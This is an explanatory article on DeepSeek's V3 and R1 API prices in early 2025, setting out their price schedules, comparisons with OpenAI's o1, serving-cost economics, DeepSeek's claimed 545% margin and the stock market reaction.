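# DeepSeek's V3 and R1 API prices and the fall in AI inference prices in early 2025

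## What DeepSeek charged, and how it compared with OpenAI

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence start-up in Hangzhou. On 26 December 2024 it released V3, a large language model (a program that reads text and writes text in reply). On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which is V3 with further training in working through problems step by step. Both models have open weights, meaning that DeepSeek published their parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run them. DeepSeek also ran the models on its own machines and sold access at prices far below those of American companies. R1 cost about one twenty-seventh as much per token as o1, the OpenAI model it most resembled. In early 2025, DeepSeek's prices became the usual example of how cheap inference (running a trained model to answer requests) could get.

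Developers buy access through an application programming interface (API). The News International's *Chinese AI DeepSeek cuts off-peak pricing for developers by up to 75%* describes it as a platform for building the company's models into other apps and web products. The developer's program sends text to the seller's computers and gets the model's text back. Sellers charge by the token. On DeepSeek's price page, *Models & Pricing*, a token is the smallest unit of text the model recognizes, such as a word, number or punctuation mark, and the charge is the number of tokens times the price. Sellers quote that price in dollars per million tokens, usually as a pair such as $15/$60, with input first and output second.

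Input is whatever the developer sends, including the question, instructions and attached documents, and output is whatever the model writes. DeepSeek also split input into two classes, cache hits and cache misses. Many programs send the same long opening with every request, and DeepSeek's servers keep recently processed text on disk. Sacra's *DeepSeek pricing incentivizes prompt reuse* explains that when a new request repeats that opening, the servers fetch the stored result instead of computing it again, and the developer pays a lower rate. The repeated text is a cache hit, and text the servers have to process afresh is a cache miss.

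R1 and o1 are both reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, and the customer pays for that working. Apidog's *Models & Pricing* (2025), a copy of DeepSeek's price page from 6 February 2025, includes a footnote stating that R1's output count covers both the chain of thought and the final answer, at the same price. A user who wants a single number may therefore pay for several thousand tokens of reasoning, so the output price determines most of the bill. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that, for a later generation of models, reasoning accounted for 94.7% of the spending on generated text in the median run, and for more than 99% with several leading models.

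### The price schedule

DeepSeek's rates moved often enough that year that a quoted price means little without a date.

| Period | Model | Input, cache miss | Input, cache hit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 to 8 February 2025 | V3, promotional | $0.14 | $0.014 | $0.28 |
| From 20 January 2025 | R1 | $0.55 | $0.14 | $2.19 |
| From 9 February 2025 (Beijing time) | V3, list price | $0.27 | $0.07 | $1.10 |
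| From 27 February 2025, 00:30 to 08:30 Beijing time | V3 and R1, off-peak | $0.135 | $0.035 | $0.55 |

*Prices in US dollars per million tokens.*

DeepSeek launched V3 at the rates it already charged for its predecessor, V2.5. In the release notice, DeepSeek (2024) said a list price of $0.27/$1.10 would apply from 8 February. Commentators cited the list price, but customers in January paid about half as much for input and a quarter as much for output.

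V3's prices rose steeply when the promotion ended, within three weeks of R1's launch. TechNode reported that the output price went from 2 yuan to 8, the price for cache misses from 1 to 2, and the price for cache hits from 0.1 to 0.5. R1 was not part of the promotion, and its prices did not change.

The night discount came at the end of February, because daytime demand was straining DeepSeek's servers. Chen, in *AI by night*, reported half price for V3 and a quarter of the usual price for R1, which brought the two models to the same rates. Aaj News' *DeepSeek introduces discounted off-peak pricing for AI model developers* (2025) pointed out that the Chinese night is daytime in Europe and the United States. That is right for America and rather generous for Europe: the window ran from 16:30 to 00:30 GMT, which is the working day in San Francisco and mostly evening in Paris. (DeepSeek went back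 to charging by the hour of day in August 2026, at different rates.)

According to BNN Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Slashes Off-Peak Prices to Balance Out AI Demand* (2025), DeepSeek had reopened credit top-ups only the day before the off-peak discount began. Until then, developers who ran out of credit could not buy R1 from DeepSeek at all, even though it was listed at $2.19.

### The ratio of 27, and its relatives

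The price page for OpenAI's *o1* gives $15 for input, $7.50 for cached input and $60 for output. Set against R1, that makes

- input: 15 ÷ 0.55 = 27.3
- output: 60 ÷ 2.19 = 27.4

The two ratios are almost equal, so any mix of uncached input and output cost about 27 times as much with o1 as with R1. For cached input the ratio was 7.50 ÷ 0.14, or about 54, so a program that repeatedly sent the same long instructions saved even more. During off-peak hours, o1's output cost about 109 times as much as R1's.

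Most of the other published figures come from rounding the same ratio. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, called R1 "around 30 times cheaper to the consumer" in an analysis that quotes output prices of $2.2 for R1 and $60 for o1, a ratio of about 27. Rounding the saving instead gives a ratio of 25, because R1's output price was 3.65% of o1's, a saving of just over 96%, and a saving of exactly 96% leaves one twenty-fifth of the price. VentureBeat gave a lower figure in early coverage, writing that R1 was "90-95% more affordable", though the price lists in the same article show a saving of 96%. A few percentage points change the ratio considerably, since a 90% saving is a ratio of 10 and a 95% saving is a ratio of 20.

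V3 answers without a long chain of working, so its rivals were ordinary chat models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When V3 was released, the software developer Simon Willison compared its list price with Claude's $3/$15 in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* and saw "a dramatic new twist" in the pricing war. For GPT-4o, Token Cost Calculator's *DeepSeek API Pricing* (2026) gives an input price of $2.50, and LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot Leaderboard* lists the OpenAI entry that matches this price at $2.50/$10. Both are aggregator sites, so the GPT-4o column below is less reliably sourced than the Claude one.

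| V3 rate | Times cheaper than GPT-4o (input / output) | Times cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional | 18 / 36 | 21 / 54 |
| List price | 9 / 9 | 11 / 14 |

At its regular price, V3 therefore cost roughly a tenth as much as its American counterparts, a much smaller gap than R1's. During the promotion, o1's output price was 214 times V3's, but that ratio compares a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers with one that answers immediately.

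### Were the products equivalent?

The price ratio of 27 is a like-for-like comparison only if R1 and o1 can do the same job. In its release notice, DeepSeek (2025) claimed "Performance on par with OpenAI-o1". The evidence is in the accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which lists 21 rows of benchmark scores for R1 and gives a score for o1 in 11 of them.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
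|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | general knowledge | 90.8 | **91.8** |
| DROP | reading long passages | **92.2** | 90.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | doctoral-level science | 71.5 | **75.7** |
| SimpleQA | obscure facts | 30.1 | **47.0** |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | **65.9** | 63.4 |
| Codeforces, percentile | programming contests | 96.3 | **96.6** |
| Codeforces, rating | programming contests | 2,029 | **2,061** |
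| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real software | **49.2** | 48.9 |
| Aider Polyglot | editing code | 53.3 | **61.7** |
| AIME 2024 | contest mathematics | **79.8** | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | mathematics | **97.3** | 96.4 |

*The higher score in each row is in bold.*

o1 leads in six rows and R1 in five. Codeforces fills two of the rows, though, and counting it once makes the score five all. The margins are more informative than the tally. R1 never wins by more than 2.5 points, while o1 wins by 4 on science questions, by 8 on code editing and by 17 on obscure facts. On mathematics and contest programming the two are as good as level. A buyer who needed factual recall was getting a weaker model for the money.

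DeepSeek also chose the benchmarks and measured R1 itself. Because access to o1 from mainland China was difficult, Guo and colleagues copied o1's scores from official reports instead of running the model under their own conditions. Epoch AI thought that o1 was probably still the better model overall, since laboratories tend to publish results that make them look good, but that the difference was small and the two were comparable for most uses. Some outside evidence for this comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. On 24 January, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model in the ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

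R1 and o1 also differed in ways that benchmark scores don't measure. Chen gives R1's context length, the most text it could handle at once, as 64,000 tokens against o1's 200,000. R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators, and DeepSeek called its structured output (answers in a fixed format that another program can read) suboptimal. OpenAI lists function calling and structured outputs among o1's supported features. For a company building software around a model, these differences can matter more than two points on a mathematics test. In R1's favour, DeepSeek let customers read the reasoning they were paying for, and its licence let them use the output to train other models.

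The benchmark evidence for V3 is somewhat stronger. In the company's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 beats the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in 20 of 22 benchmark comparisons and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 16. Claude's six wins include SWE-bench Verified, the test in the set closest to what professional programmers pay for, where it leads by almost nine points.

### From price per token to cost per task

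Customers want answers but pay by the token. A single request might have 2,000 input tokens, all cache misses, and 8,000 output tokens, most of them used for reasoning.

- R1: 2,000 × $0.55/million + 8,000 × $2.19/million = $0.0011 + $0.0175 = about $0.019
- o1: 2,000 × $15/million + 8,000 × $60/million = $0.03 + $0.48 = $0.51

o1 again costs 27 times as much as R1, because both models generate the same number of tokens. If R1 needed twice as many output tokens to reach the same answer, it would cost $0.036, and o1 would cost about 14 times as much. At 32,768 output tokens, the limit DeepSeek set in its own benchmark runs, R1 would cost $0.07, still about a seventh of o1's cost. R1 would cost as much as o1 only if it generated about 232,000 tokens to o1's 8,000.

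A model that looks cheap per token can turn out expensive if it produces long working of little use, which *OckBench* (2025) calls the "Overthinking Tax". Guo and colleagues admit that R1 overthinks simple questions, but Epoch AI suspected that its working might be shorter on average than o1's.

ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles meant to be unlike anything in a model's training. R1 used about 6,000 tokens per puzzle and solved 15.8%. OpenAI's o1 used 7,000 tokens and solved 20.5% on its lowest effort setting, and used 22,000 and solved 35% on its highest. R1 therefore used no more tokens than o1 but solved fewer puzzles, and o1 could solve more by using more tokens. The same table lists a cost per puzzle of $0.06 for R1 and $0.43 for o1 on low effort, a difference of only about seven times. The R1 figure implies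 a rate of about $10 per million tokens, more than four times what DeepSeek charged. R1's weights were open, so its price depended on who was running it. At DeepSeek's own price, R1 would have cost a little over a cent per puzzle, and o1 on low effort would have cost about 33 times as much.

As a second check, *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet* (Willison, 2025) compares the total cost of running every problem in that independent coding benchmark. o1 on high effort completed 61.7% for $186.50. R1 working together with Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 64.0% for $13.29, about one-fourteenth of the cost. This isn't a direct comparison of R1 with o1, because Claude contributed to the score and its much more expensive tokens account for part of the $13.29. Still, a developer could match o1's performance on this benchmark for a small fraction of the cost, though not for as little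 as one twenty-seventh.

At night V3 and R1 cost the same per token, but R1 cost more to use because it writes out its working and V3 mostly does not. DeepSeek has no published figure for the difference across a common set of tasks, but OpenAI's models give an idea of its size. According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, o1 produced more than 44 million tokens on a group of seven benchmarks, about eight times as many as GPT-4o, which produced about 5.5 million. If the ratio were the same for R1 and V3, a customer who switched from V3 to R1 at night would have paid about eight times as much for output.

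## Why DeepSeek could charge so little

The price of a token is its serving cost (what the seller spends on hardware to process it) times a markup. R1 could undercut o1 because it was cheaper to serve, because DeepSeek took a smaller markup than OpenAI, or both:

price ratio (27) = ratio of serving costs × ratio of markups

DeepSeek has published enough for outsiders to work out its cost and markup, but OpenAI has not disclosed these figures for o1, so estimates of them are largely guesswork.

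### How the design cuts the cost

R1 and V3 have the same architecture, so a token costs about the same to serve from either. For every new token, the chips fetch the model's parameters from memory, fetch a stored record of the conversation so far, and do the arithmetic. If the seller handles many conversations together, in a batch, the chips can fetch the parameters once and use them for everyone. *Token economics* (2026) splits the cost along these lines. For a batch of B conversations,

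cost per token = (cost of fetching the parameters ÷ B) + cost of fetching one conversation's record + cost of one token's arithmetic

When the chips serve a single conversation, they read the model's weights from memory to produce just one token, so the first term is much larger than the others. In a very large batch, many tokens share that read, and the first term falls close to zero for each token.

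DeepSeek reduced the arithmetic per token with a mixture-of-experts design. Most layers of the model contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and each token uses 8 of them, plus one more that all tokens share. Epoch AI calculated that the 256-expert pools hold 653 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Each token passes through only 37 billion parameters, or 5.5%, so it needs about one-eighteenth of the arithmetic of a conventional model of the same size. All the experts still have to be kept in memory, because the next token might use any of them. At one byte per parameter, the whole model takes up 671 gigabytes, which is more than a server with eight of DeepSeek's 80-gigabyte chips can hold.

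The stored record of a conversation, known as the KV cache, grows with every token. DeepSeek compresses it with a technique called multi-head latent attention. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) puts the reduction at about 93.3% compared with standard attention, to about one-fifteenth of the size. The chips then have less data to fetch and can fit more conversations in the same memory, but they have to do more arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the arithmetic for attention equals the arithmetic on the parameters once a conversation reaches about 5,000 tokens, whereas Meta's Llama 3 70B reaches that point at about 50,000.

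That leaves batching, which the mixture-of-experts design makes harder. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts, each expert sees on average one token in 32. A batch of 128 conversations gives it only four tokens, so a chip does little work each time it fetches an expert. DeepSeek therefore needs very large batches, and its *Day 6*, a description of its serving system, explains how it gets them. To write output, DeepSeek groups 18 servers, with 144 chips in total, and spreads the experts across them. Each chip holds only two experts from the pool, plus the shared one, and receives tokens for them from conversations all over the group. This makes 288 places for the 256 experts, and the other 32 hold spare copies. The speeds DeepSeek reported imply that one group was writing roughly 12,700 replies at once, enough to give each expert hundreds of tokens at a time.

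Spreading the experts out means data has to travel between servers, so DeepSeek splits each batch in two and computes on one half while the other is in transit. Some experts are also used far more than others, and a single overloaded chip holds up the entire group, which the spare copies help prevent. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by the team behind the open-source serving software SGLang, found that balancing the load this way made the system read input 1.49 times as fast and write output 2.54 times as fast.

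### What customers gave up

Large batches slow down replies. The software engineer Sean Goedecke describes a queue in which each user's next token waits until the server has collected enough others to process with it. At the end of February 2025, DeepSeek's users were getting 20 to 22 tokens per second. At that speed, an answer of 8,000 tokens, including reasoning, took more than six minutes.

The service seems to have slowed as demand grew. Epoch AI put R1's speed at around 50 tokens per second in January, and Zhu Liang measured about 34 at the end of that month in *DeepSeek R1: Comparing Pricing and Speed Across Providers*. In the same tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran at 84 and GPT-4o at 117.

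Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025), in *DeepSeek Debrief*, argue that DeepSeek chose to offer a slow service. It made users wait many seconds for the first token and set a low limit on the length of conversations, which kept the number of chips serving customers to a minimum and left the rest for research. Other sellers charge much more for speed. *Token economics* describes fast modes that cost about six times as much for two and a half times the speed. R1's price was therefore low partly because the service was slow. But this can't explain much of the price gap with o1 in January, because Epoch AI judged R1 no slower than o1 at the time.

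### DeepSeek's accounts for one day

On 1 March 2025 DeepSeek published figures for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February, Beijing time. Baptista's Reuters report, *China's DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day*, described this as the first time the company had revealed anything about its margins on inference.

Over the day V3 and R1 together occupied an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. (The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules, with the same computing power but slower connections between chips.) DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip per hour:

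226.75 × 8 × $2 × 24 = $87,072

For revenue, DeepSeek supposed that every token had paid R1's full price.

| Tokens | Quantity | R1 price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, cache hit | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Input, cache miss | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total was $562,027, and the small difference comes from rounding the token counts. The cost-profit margin is revenue minus cost, divided by cost:

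(562,027 − 87,072) ÷ 87,072 = 5.45, or 545%

Most companies would instead report a gross margin, which divides profit by revenue and can't exceed 100%. The gross margin for the same day was 84.5%.

The cost of a single token follows from the speed of the servers. A server costs $16 an hour. It can read 73,700 input tokens per second or write 14,800 output tokens per second, so

- input: $16 ÷ 265 million tokens per hour = $0.06 per million
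- output: $16 ÷ 53 million tokens per hour = $0.30 per million

Output costs five times as much as input because the chips can process a whole question at once but must generate the answer one token at a time. Multiplying these costs by the day's traffic gives about $87,100, almost exactly DeepSeek's total, so the figures are at least consistent. The input figure is an average that includes cache hits, which take very little computation. If all of the input cost is assigned to uncached tokens, they cost about $0.14 per million.

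R1's output price was therefore about seven times its serving cost. But much of the traffic went to V3, and DeepSeek had charged several prices that winter. Here is the same day's traffic priced at each rate.

| If every token had paid | Revenue | Cost-profit margin |
|---|---|---|
| R1's full price | $562,027 | 545% |
| V3's list price | $280,560 | 222% |
| The off-peak price | $140,280 | 61% |
| V3's promotional price | $89,068 | 2% |

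DeepSeek's promotional rates were $0.14 for fresh input and $0.28 for output. Its serving costs at the end of February work out at $0.14 and $0.30, so on these numbers the promotion was priced roughly at cost.

### What the 545% leaves out

DeepSeek wrote that its actual revenue was "substantially lower" for three reasons: V3 cost less than R1, prices were discounted at night, and people using the website or app paid nothing, although their tokens are in the count. Charging everybody R1's price would not have fixed this. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek's 'Theoretical' Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) pointed out that people used the models in large part because they were cheap, and would have made far fewer requests at the higher price.

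The cost figure is also incomplete, because it excludes staff, research and model training. It leaves out most idle capacity as well, since DeepSeek moved servers to research at night and stopped counting them. DeepSeek used 278 servers at peak. A company with no other use for them would have paid for all 278 around the clock, and its margin would have been 426%.

The $2 rent is also notional, since DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, but it is a fair guess at the market rate. Lee's *Are frontier labs making 80+% gross margins on LLM inference?* put long-term H100 rents at $1.75 to $2.50. At $2.50, the margin at R1 prices falls to 416%. None of these adjustments comes close to making a fully paid R1 token unprofitable.

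The free users matter far more. DeepSeek's theoretical revenue comes to about $205 million a year. In August 2026 The Information's *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* put revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at $70.7 million, roughly ten times the total for 2025. That implies about $7 million for 2025, or 3% of the theoretical sum. Serving costs at the February rate would have been about $32 million a year. The comparison is rough because traffic didn't stay at the February level, but it suggests that paying customers covered only a fraction of the cost of serving everyone.

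The company as a whole was even further from profit. DeepSeek had a net loss of 935 million yuan in 2025, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven-month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan*, and spent about 1.2 billion yuan (about $170 million) on AI infrastructure that year, according to Zhang Yaqi's report for Wallstreetcn (2026). It could make money on each token it sold through the API and still lose a great deal overall.

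### Was the price a subsidy?

Before the disclosure, informed outsiders thought that DeepSeek was making little or no profit on its API. Epoch AI argued in January 2025 that the company was selling close to marginal cost and that the price gap with o1 was "probably mostly due to OpenAI's large markups", though it couldn't rule out that R1 was more efficient. Patel and colleagues wrote on 31 January that DeepSeek was providing inference "at cost to gain market share".

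One of their reasons was that Google sold a comparable reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, for even less and was unlikely to be selling it at cost. This is an odd argument for a subsidy, because if Google could make money at a lower price than R1's, a seller could also make money at R1's price.

The February figures suggest that Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues were right about V3, which was still at its promotional price when they wrote, and wrong about R1. This calls for some caution because R1 replied faster in January. If smaller batches were the reason, a million tokens would have cost more than $0.30 to generate. But the cost would have had to be seven times higher to eliminate the markup on output.

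All of this relies on DeepSeek's own numbers, which nobody has audited. There are two ways to check them from outside.

In May 2025 the SGLang team reproduced DeepSeek's approach, using several of the software components that DeepSeek had released in February. The team ran V3 on 12 servers with eight H100 chips each. With inputs of 2,000 tokens, each server generated 22,282 tokens per second. LMSYS put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, which corresponds to a rent of $2 per chip-hour, the same rate DeepSeek had assumed.

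That is a third less than DeepSeek's $0.30, but the test conditions were easier. Conversations on DeepSeek's servers averaged 4,989 tokens. When the team lengthened the inputs to 4,000 tokens and simulated another of DeepSeek's techniques, in which the model predicts more than one token at a time, output fell to 17,373 tokens per second, or about $0.26 per million tokens. The team also tested reading and writing separately, as if the other stage had unlimited resources, and tuned the load balancing to the test data. Users would have received about 10 tokens per second, half of DeepSeek's speed. A real service would therefore cost more than $0.20 per million tokens. Still, an outside team came within 7% of the writing speed in DeepSeek's published profiling data, using half as many servers as DeepSeek uses in a group, which makes it hard to believe that DeepSeek made up its throughput figures.

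The second check is what other companies charged for R1. They could sell it because its weights are open, and they had no obvious reason to subsidise another company's model. Zhu Liang collected their prices between 29 and 31 January 2025.

| Seller | Input / output, per million tokens | Tokens per second | Longest conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $0.55 / $2.19 | 34 | 64,000 |
| DeepInfra | $0.85 / $2.50 | 9 | 16,000 |
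| Hyperbolic | $2.00 / $2.00 | 23 | 131,000 |
| Together | $7.00 / $7.00 | 10 | 164,000 |
| Fireworks | $8.00 / $8.00 | 16 | 160,000 |

People who suspected a subsidy could point to the bottom two rows, where specialist hosts charged $7 or $8 compared with DeepSeek's $2.19. But hosts did not all start with high prices and lower them later. Within ten days of R1's release, two were already selling it for about what DeepSeek charged. The sample request of 2,000 input and 8,000 output tokens cost $0.019 at DeepSeek and $0.020 at Hyperbolic. DeepInfra was nearly as cheap, though its service was slow and accepted only short conversations.

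The high prices at Together and Fireworks are also weak evidence of high costs. In the SGLang tests, output was generated at less than a fifth of the speed when the model was divided between chips in a conventional way, which puts the cost at about $1 per million tokens on fully occupied machines. Together and Fireworks were charging seven or eight times that. They may have had many idle machines, or they may have seen no need to charge less while OpenAI was charging $60.

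Some hosts did struggle. TechNode's *Luchen Technology becomes first to drop DeepSeek API over cost concerns* (2025) reported that Luchen, a Chinese infrastructure company, announced the end of its DeepSeek service on the day DeepSeek published its accounts. Insiders blamed high running costs, and the founder, You Yang, publicly questioned DeepSeek's cost calculations. But Luchen's case was unusual. According to unwire.hk (2025), Luchen had launched its R1 service only in early February, on Huawei's Ascend chips. It also lacked DeepSeek's traffic, and the system is cheap to run only when it handles thousands of conversations at once.

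Zhou and colleagues found that by May several of the better-equipped hosts had matched DeepSeek's price for R1, with much shorter waits. Two of them, Lambda and Nebius, also accepted conversations more than two and a half times as long as DeepSeek did. Any one of these companies might have been selling at a loss to attract customers, but it is less likely that they all were.

Prices from late 2026 are weaker evidence. They show little about what it cost to serve R1 when it was new, because hardware and software had improved by then and few buyers still wanted the old models. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts R1 0528 input price, raises V4 Pro input price* (2026) lists the May 2025 update of R1 at $0.50/$2.18 and V3 at about $0.26/$1.03 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, on 29 November 2026. These prices almost exactly match DeepSeek's list prices from early 2025. For the original R1, Artificial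 Analysis' *DeepSeek R1 (Jan '25) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* shows hosts' prices still differing by a factor of up to 4.5.

DeepSeek's later margins don't fit the subsidy theory well either. A company that sells below cost to win customers eventually has to raise its prices, and DeepSeek did so in August 2026. Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026) reported that the price of output from its V4-Flash model would rise from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak hours. But The Standard puts the gross margin on DeepSeek's API at 82.9% for the seven months before the increase, close to the theoretical 84.5% of February 2025. Unlike the earlier figure, the 82.9% covers only tokens that customers paid for.

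### OpenAI's half of the equation

If DeepSeek charged about seven times what R1 cost to serve, the gap between R1's price and o1's could come from OpenAI's higher markup, its higher serving cost, or both. If o1 cost the same $0.30 per million output tokens to serve, its $60 price was 200 times its cost, and the whole gap was markup. If OpenAI instead took the same sevenfold markup as DeepSeek, o1 cost about $8 per million output tokens to serve, and the whole gap was serving cost.

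*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) roughly estimates that a leading model of 2025 cost $1 to $2 per million tokens to serve, before any markup. If o1 was in that range, it cost three to seven times as much to serve as R1, and OpenAI's markup was four to eight times DeepSeek's. Higher costs and a higher markup would then matter about equally. But the estimate counts only arithmetic, at an idealised cost, and assumes a model that uses all its parameters for every token. The same method gives about $0.04 for a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters, a seventh of what DeepSeek's servers cost in practice. If it underestimates o1's cost by the same factor, o1 cost $7 to $14 per million tokens, and higher costs alone could roughly account for the price gap. Epoch AI may well have been right that OpenAI was charging far above cost, but nobody can show it without knowing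 what o1 cost to run.

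## How stock markets and rival sellers reacted

On Monday 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, shares in Nvidia fell 17%. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train and run AI models, lost between $589 billion and $593 billion in market value, depending on the estimate. According to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*, this was the largest one-day loss for any company in US history. The previous record, $279 billion, was also Nvidia's, set in September 2024. Broadcom, another chip company, also fell 17% and lost $200 billion in market value, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index dropped 3.1%.

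Stocks outside technology and electricity did fairly well on Monday. Milwaukee Independent reported that most US stocks rose and the Dow Jones index gained 0.7%. Nvidia regained about 8% on Tuesday, which left it roughly 10% below Friday's close, according to Morningstar's *DeepSeek revelation hits US chip stocks, ASX data centres and uranium*.

The timing of the market reaction is odd because almost all of the information was already public. DeepSeek had published V3 and its training cost on 26 December, and R1 and its price on 20 January. Its audience then grew over the weekend, when its free app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US download chart. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) attributes the delay to investors waiting for adoption figures and outside analyses. The app's success may also have given investors new information, since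 it showed that ordinary people would switch to a cheaply made model.

### The $5.6 million training run

Most of the coverage quoted the cost of training V3. DeepSeek calculated this figure in its technical report by multiplying the hours its H800 chips spent on the final training run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
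| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which turns it into a usable assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Accounts give either $5.3 million or $5.6 million because some quote only the first row. Turning V3 into R1 cost extra. Taboga cites a later figure of about $294,000 for the reinforcement learning, the stage in which R1 generated answers to problems and received rewards for correct ones.

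The chip-hours are believable. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, and V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

V3's training averaged about 340 trillion operations per second on each chip over 2.664 million chip-hours, or about a third of the H800's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Much of the training used 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip runs twice as fast, so DeepSeek didn't need extraordinary efficiency to finish in that many chip-hours.

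The $5.6 million total for training V3 leaves out staff, earlier research and failed experiments. A fair comparison is with other single training runs. Taboga gives the Stanford AI Index's estimates of $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. By these estimates, the three models cost 14 to 34 times as much to train as V3. The press often made a much less fair comparison. Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) compared the cost of V3's one run with the billions that American companies had invested in AI. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek itself has spent well over $500 million on hardware over the company's life.

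### What were investors afraid of?

Stock markets and rival sellers had at least three things to react to: a cheap training run, cheap tokens and a Chinese rival. An analyst quoted in Fortune covered most of this with the phrase "the threat of discount Chinese AI models". The pattern of gains and losses helps to show which of these explains the reaction.

| Companies | Change on 27 January |
|---|---|
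| Power: Vistra, GE Vernova, Constellation Energy | −28%, −21.5%, −20.8% |
| Chips: Nvidia, Broadcom | −17%, −17% |
| Data centres: Oracle | −14% |
| US companies with AI models of their own: Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | −4.2%, −2.1%, +0.2%, +1.9% |
| Apple | +3.3% |
| Chinese technology companies: Alibaba, Tencent | +2.9%, +1.4% |

*Figures from Taboga, NBC DFW, and Hansen and Alpert (2025), in *AI Stock Rout*.*

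Investors seem to have worried more about lower demand for data centres than about a Chinese competitor. Vistra, an electricity generator that doesn't compete with DeepSeek, lost more than a quarter of its value, probably because investors now expected fewer data centres to need its power. A new competitor should have hurt the companies that sell American models most. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares, but Alphabet, which owns Google's models, and Microsoft, which had a large stake in OpenAI, lost comparatively little.

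Taboga compares the January 2025 sell-off with the market reaction in July 2026, when another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. That model was also close to the best American models, but it cost $3/$15, and Moonshot did not claim that training it had been unusually cheap. The S&P 500 fell by 1.5% both times, but chip stocks fell much less after the release of a strong Chinese model without the low costs. Nvidia lost only 4.6% in July 2026, while two rival Chinese model developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, lost 35.1% and 17.1%. The comparison is limited because neither Zhipu nor MiniMax has a figure for January 2025, both episodes fell in an earnings season, and the second coincided with renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga describes the pattern without making a causal claim.

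It is hard to tell from share prices whether investors were reacting to low training costs or low token prices, because either would mean fewer chips for the same work. Commentary on the day was mostly about training. NBC DFW and Fortune gave the training cost, and Hansen and Alpert quoted an analyst on "materially lower training costs", but none of the three gave a price per token. Investors seem to have reacted mainly to the $5.6 million training cost, which DeepSeek had published a month earlier.

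### Who gained

Cheap AI is good for companies that buy it. Zhao (2026), in *Open-source generative AI and firm value*, used an event study to test whether investors agreed. This method estimates the return a company's shares would normally have had and treats the difference between the actual and estimated returns, called the abnormal return, as the effect of the event.

In a draft of *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, Zhao (2025) counted how often US companies mentioned generative AI in their 2023 and 2024 earnings calls, and split the companies at the median into high and low exposure. AI providers and hardware makers formed a separate group. The study window covered the six trading days from R1's release to 28 January, and the model of normal returns accounted for the overall market, company size, and the difference between cheap and expensive stocks.

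High-exposure companies beat low-exposure ones by 1.2%, worth about $200 billion across the 733 companies in the high-exposure group. The providers and hardware makers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%. Among high-exposure companies, the gain was larger at those short of money, which fits the idea that price mattered. It was also larger at those with secrets to protect, which may have cared more about running R1 on their own machines than about DeepSeek's prices. Zhao found no reversal in the following month.

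A gain of 1.2% is small, and the measure of exposure is crude, since a company can talk about AI on an earnings call without using much of it. Still, the result is some evidence against a general panic about AI, because shares in companies that might use it rose slightly while shares in its suppliers fell.

### Does cheaper AI mean fewer chips?

The case for selling Nvidia rests on a simple identity:

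chips needed = tokens processed × chip time per token

If DeepSeek's methods cut the chip time per token to a tenth and people use AI as much as before, the world needs a tenth as many chips. If usage grows fivefold, it needs half as many, and if usage grows twentyfold, it needs twice as many. Economists call the last case the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption.

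Several people made this argument within hours. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor wrote that the industry would end up "wanting more compute, not less" and recommended buying Nvidia. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the world would want "a LOT" of AI (Axios, *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models*, 2025). Altman was not neutral, since he had just announced a $500 billion programme of data centres. Brian Colello, an equity strategist at Morningstar, argued more modestly that buyers already wanted more chips than Nvidia could make, so they could become more efficient and still buy every chip available.

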